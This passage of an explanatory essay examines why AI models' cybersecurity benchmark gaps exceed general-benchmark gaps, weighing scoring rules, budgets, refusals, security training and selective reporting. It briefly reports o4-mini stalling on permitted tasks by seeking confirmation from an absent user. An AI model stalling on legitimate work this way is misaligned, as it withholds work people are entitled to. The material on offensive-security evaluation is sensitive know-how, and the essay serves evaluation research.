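| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

The arithmetic is the same as for compounding errors, but the argument is about measurement. Someone who sees only the last column may think the model suddenly gained a new ability.

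*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) made this argument about abilities that seemed to appear abruptly as developers built larger models. The researchers gave arithmetic problems to GPT-3 models of different sizes. When an answer counted only if every digit was right, accuracy seemed to jump in the largest models. When the researchers measured how far each answer was from the right one, the same outputs showed steady improvement as the models got larger. They also found that more than 92% of the sudden abilities claimed on a large collection of tasks appeared under two strict scoring rules.

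The researchers also argue that small tests can hide a low success rate. Models that seemed to have no ability at all succeeded occasionally when the researchers gave them many more problems. ExploitBench has only 41 flaws, so a model that succeeded on 2% of such flaws would still score zero 44% of the time.

Strict scoring can create a sudden jump in performance, but later work also found jumps that remain under a gentler score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training and scored them by the probability they gave to the correct answer. Performance still rose sharply once the training error fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random starting point and found that they still formed separate clusters on a continuous score. The survey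 *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes that the choice of score explains the jump on other tasks, such as modular arithmetic.

Exploitation tests that give partial credit support Schaeffer and colleagues in one comparison and contradict them in another. GPT-5.5 completed no exploits in Lee and Brumley's main run of ExploitBench, but in CAISI's run, which gave partial credit, Mythos Preview scored only 1.4 times as high as GPT-5.5. Much of the apparent gap between these two models therefore comes from counting only completed exploits.

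In the Firefox test without the two easiest flaws, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.6 completed many exploits, but Mythos Preview usually got partway and Opus 4.6 rarely did. Without partial credit, the two models would have looked closer than they were.

Scoring models by money can also distort the gap between them. In SCONE-bench, Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12 smart contracts, and that no other model could exploit one of them, makina, in eight trials. If the next-best model missed only that contract, Mythos Preview's large lead in simulated money came from exploiting one more contract.

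Strict scoring matters less in most discovery tests because they only require a simple crash. On Anthropic's test of 7,000 entry points, Mythos Preview still led by a little over a factor of two at the lowest tiers. Evaluators can separate the effect of strict scoring from differences in ability by scoring the same runs both strictly and leniently, and by giving weak models enough attempts to measure very low success rates. A strict score is still the right one for a browser maker who wants to know whether a model can break in.

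### When the money runs out

A spending limit barely affects a model that answers a question in one reply, but on a long search it can stop an expensive model before it finishes reading the code. A $10 limit buys 2 million tokens from a model that costs $5 per million, and 10 million from one that costs $1 per million.

In Shi and colleagues' tests, the $10 cap created most of the gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 at finding a crash. Removing it brought the two models almost level, and the odds ratio between them fell from 3.2 to 1.1. The cap had much less effect in the patch-only setting, which takes less work. Removing it there raised Opus 4.6's score by only 1.7 points.

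GPT-5.4 still had its cap in this comparison, so it might have moved ahead again without one. A buyer with $10 per task has good reason to prefer the model that did better for $10, but the capped result doesn't measure what each model can do with a larger budget.

For exploitation, a longer time limit can widen the gap between models. In ExploitGym's six-hour experiment, Mythos Preview made use of the extra time and Opus 4.6 did not, so a shorter limit would have made the difference between them look smaller.

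An evaluator can check whether the budget caused a gap between models by plotting each model's success against both tokens and dollars until the curves flatten. If the curves meet, the models differed in price or speed. If they level off at different heights, the budget didn't cause the gap.

### Refusals and requests for permission

Models decline security tasks much more often than science questions, so refusals can widen the gaps between models' scores on security tests without affecting their scores on science tests. A model can also decline a task without openly refusing. When Wang and colleagues first ran CyberGym, OpenAI's o4-mini reproduced under 3% of the flaws despite its strong results on other coding tests. Instead of acting, it often asked the user to confirm an action or told the user to carry it out, although no user was there to respond.

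Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training caused the model to stop and ask for permission, but a general tendency to check with the user could also explain it. They didn't test a version without the safety training. A harness that replied "go ahead" to every such request would have shown how much of the low score came from waiting.

CyberBench has two entries for Claude Opus 5.5 with very different scores. The higher one is labeled "CVP", which probably refers to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Cheng and colleagues describe the program as a way to block suspicious requests without cutting off people who defend their own software. The odds ratio between the two entries is 2.4, about the same as between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 on the crash test. If the entries differ only in level of access, safeguards alone can produce a gap that large.

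A model that scores 40% and refuses 30% of the tasks would score between 40% and 70% without refusals. If it solved the refused tasks as often as the others, it would score 40/70, or 57%. The evaluator can narrow the range only by running the same model with its safeguards off.

Newer models often refuse more than older ones, so refusals are a poor explanation for the newer models' lead. In MobileCybench, Opus 5 refused more often than Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused most of the Cybench challenges, finished far behind the older GPT-5.5. In these tests, safeguards probably hid some of the newer models' progress.

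### Training for security

A developer can also train a model on security tasks. This might raise its security scores a lot and its science scores hardly at all, which could make models differ more on security tasks than on general benchmarks.

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities". They attribute the model's skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and say the same improvements made it better at patching. A model not explicitly trained to find vulnerabilities might still learn about them from published reports in its training data, or from practising on ordinary programs that crash. Outsiders can't inspect Mythos Preview's training, and Anthropic is the only source for the statement.

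An early result from Wang and colleagues shows that training in general programming doesn't automatically transfer to reproducing vulnerabilities. They tested three models trained to repair ordinary software problems for the SWE-bench benchmark. All three did well on SWE-bench, but each reproduced under 2% of CyberGym's vulnerabilities. These models were small, with 32 billion parameters each, so a much larger model might still transfer its skills. DeepSeek-V3, a far larger general-purpose model, also reproduced only 3.6%.

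Specialised models offer some evidence in the other direction, since GPT-5.5-Cyber led ordinary GPT-5.5 by more on ExploitGym than on CyberGym. But the security version may just refuse fewer requests. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the difference comes from training until the company publishes results for both versions with safeguards off.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were equally good at finding flaws but differed widely in how well they exploited them. Security training could explain that gap, but so could a moderate difference in general ability that only shows up on harder tasks.

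A developer could settle whether security training explains the differences between models by copying one partly trained model and training the two copies for equally long, one on security tasks and the other on ordinary programming. Outsiders can run a weaker test by plotting security scores against scores on long programming tasks for 20 or 30 models and looking for models that do much better at security than the trend predicts. If all of one developer's models were above the trend, that would suggest that something in their training favours security, but it wouldn't identify what.

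### Which results developers publish

Developers run many tests and choose which ones to put in an announcement. Suppose two models are equally good, and each of ten independent tests has a 2.5% chance of showing a convincing lead for the newer one by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975^10, or 22%. With 20 tests it is 40%.

Luck can't account for a result like 157 exploits against 15. But the choice of which results to present can still mislead readers about a real gap, by showing them the skill on which the new model improved most. Carlini and colleagues explain that they turned to searches for zero-days because Mythos Preview had mostly reached the top of their older benchmarks. That is a sensible reason, but it also means they dropped tests on which the new model couldn't pull far ahead. In their post, they give the Firefox result as 181 exploits against two, while the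 result without the two easiest flaws is in the much longer system card.

Readers also couldn't check most of the zero-days when the post appeared, because over 99% of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had found were still unpatched. For some of them, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document it promised to release later. Once the document is released, anyone can use the hash to confirm that it hasn't changed since the hash was published, but the hashes give no information about searches that found nothing.

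Selective reporting can't fully explain the gap between models in exploitation, because CAISI's independent run of ExploitBench also put Mythos Preview first. The results of the crash test on 7,000 entry points have less support, because Anthropic chose the targets, ran the models and published the summary. An outside evaluator could settle the question by publishing the tests, models and limits before the first run and then reporting every result.

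### Separating the explanations

| Explanation | Discovery | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Errors compound | Plausible, but no published test measures every stage | Supported in part, since the gap on ExploitBench also widens for other reasons |
| General benchmarks are near their ceiling | Supported by the older patching results | Supported against programming tests, weaker against science questions |
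| All-or-nothing scoring | Little support | Explains much of GPT-5.5's distance from Mythos Preview, but not Opus 4.6's |
| Budgets and prices | Strongly supported in CyberGym-E2E | Contradicted in ExploitGym, where more time widened the gap |
| Refusals | Strongly supported for released products, but not for the lead of newer models | The same |
| Security training | Unknown | Possible, but hard to separate from fewer refusals |
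| Selective reporting | Possible, because the main comparison is Anthropic's own | May exaggerate the gap, but didn't create it |

One experiment could test most of these explanations. An evaluator would plant flaws in real codebases, write ordinary programming tasks for the same codebases, and use a reference model to match the two sets for difficulty. Every model would attempt both sets in the same harness. The evaluator would then change one condition at a time.

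| Change | What it means if the extra gap in security shrinks |
|---|---|
| Compare with the matched programming tasks, not with published general benchmarks | The old benchmarks were too easy, or tested a different skill |
| Start every agent from a correct halfway point | Errors in the earlier stages were compounding |
| Give credit for each stage | All-or-nothing scoring exaggerated the gap |
| Raise the limit until every model's score levels off | Price or speed was holding some models back |
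| Turn the safeguards off | Refusals were lowering some scores |

Publishing the full plan beforehand deals with selective reporting. If models still differ more on the security tasks after all five changes, specialised training becomes a more likely cause, but only the controlled training experiment could confirm it.

The evaluator needs many tasks because the experiment compares two gaps, each with its own error. With 100 tasks of each kind and scores near 50%, the security odds ratio would have to be about 2.2 times the programming odds ratio to make chance an unlikely explanation. With 400 of each kind, 1.5 times would be enough. Six models attempting each of those 800 tasks once would take 4,800 runs. At $10 a run, roughly AISI's average for its long attempts, that would cost $48,000, not including tests of the five changes. The evaluator could save money by testing the changes on only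 the two or three models that are furthest apart.
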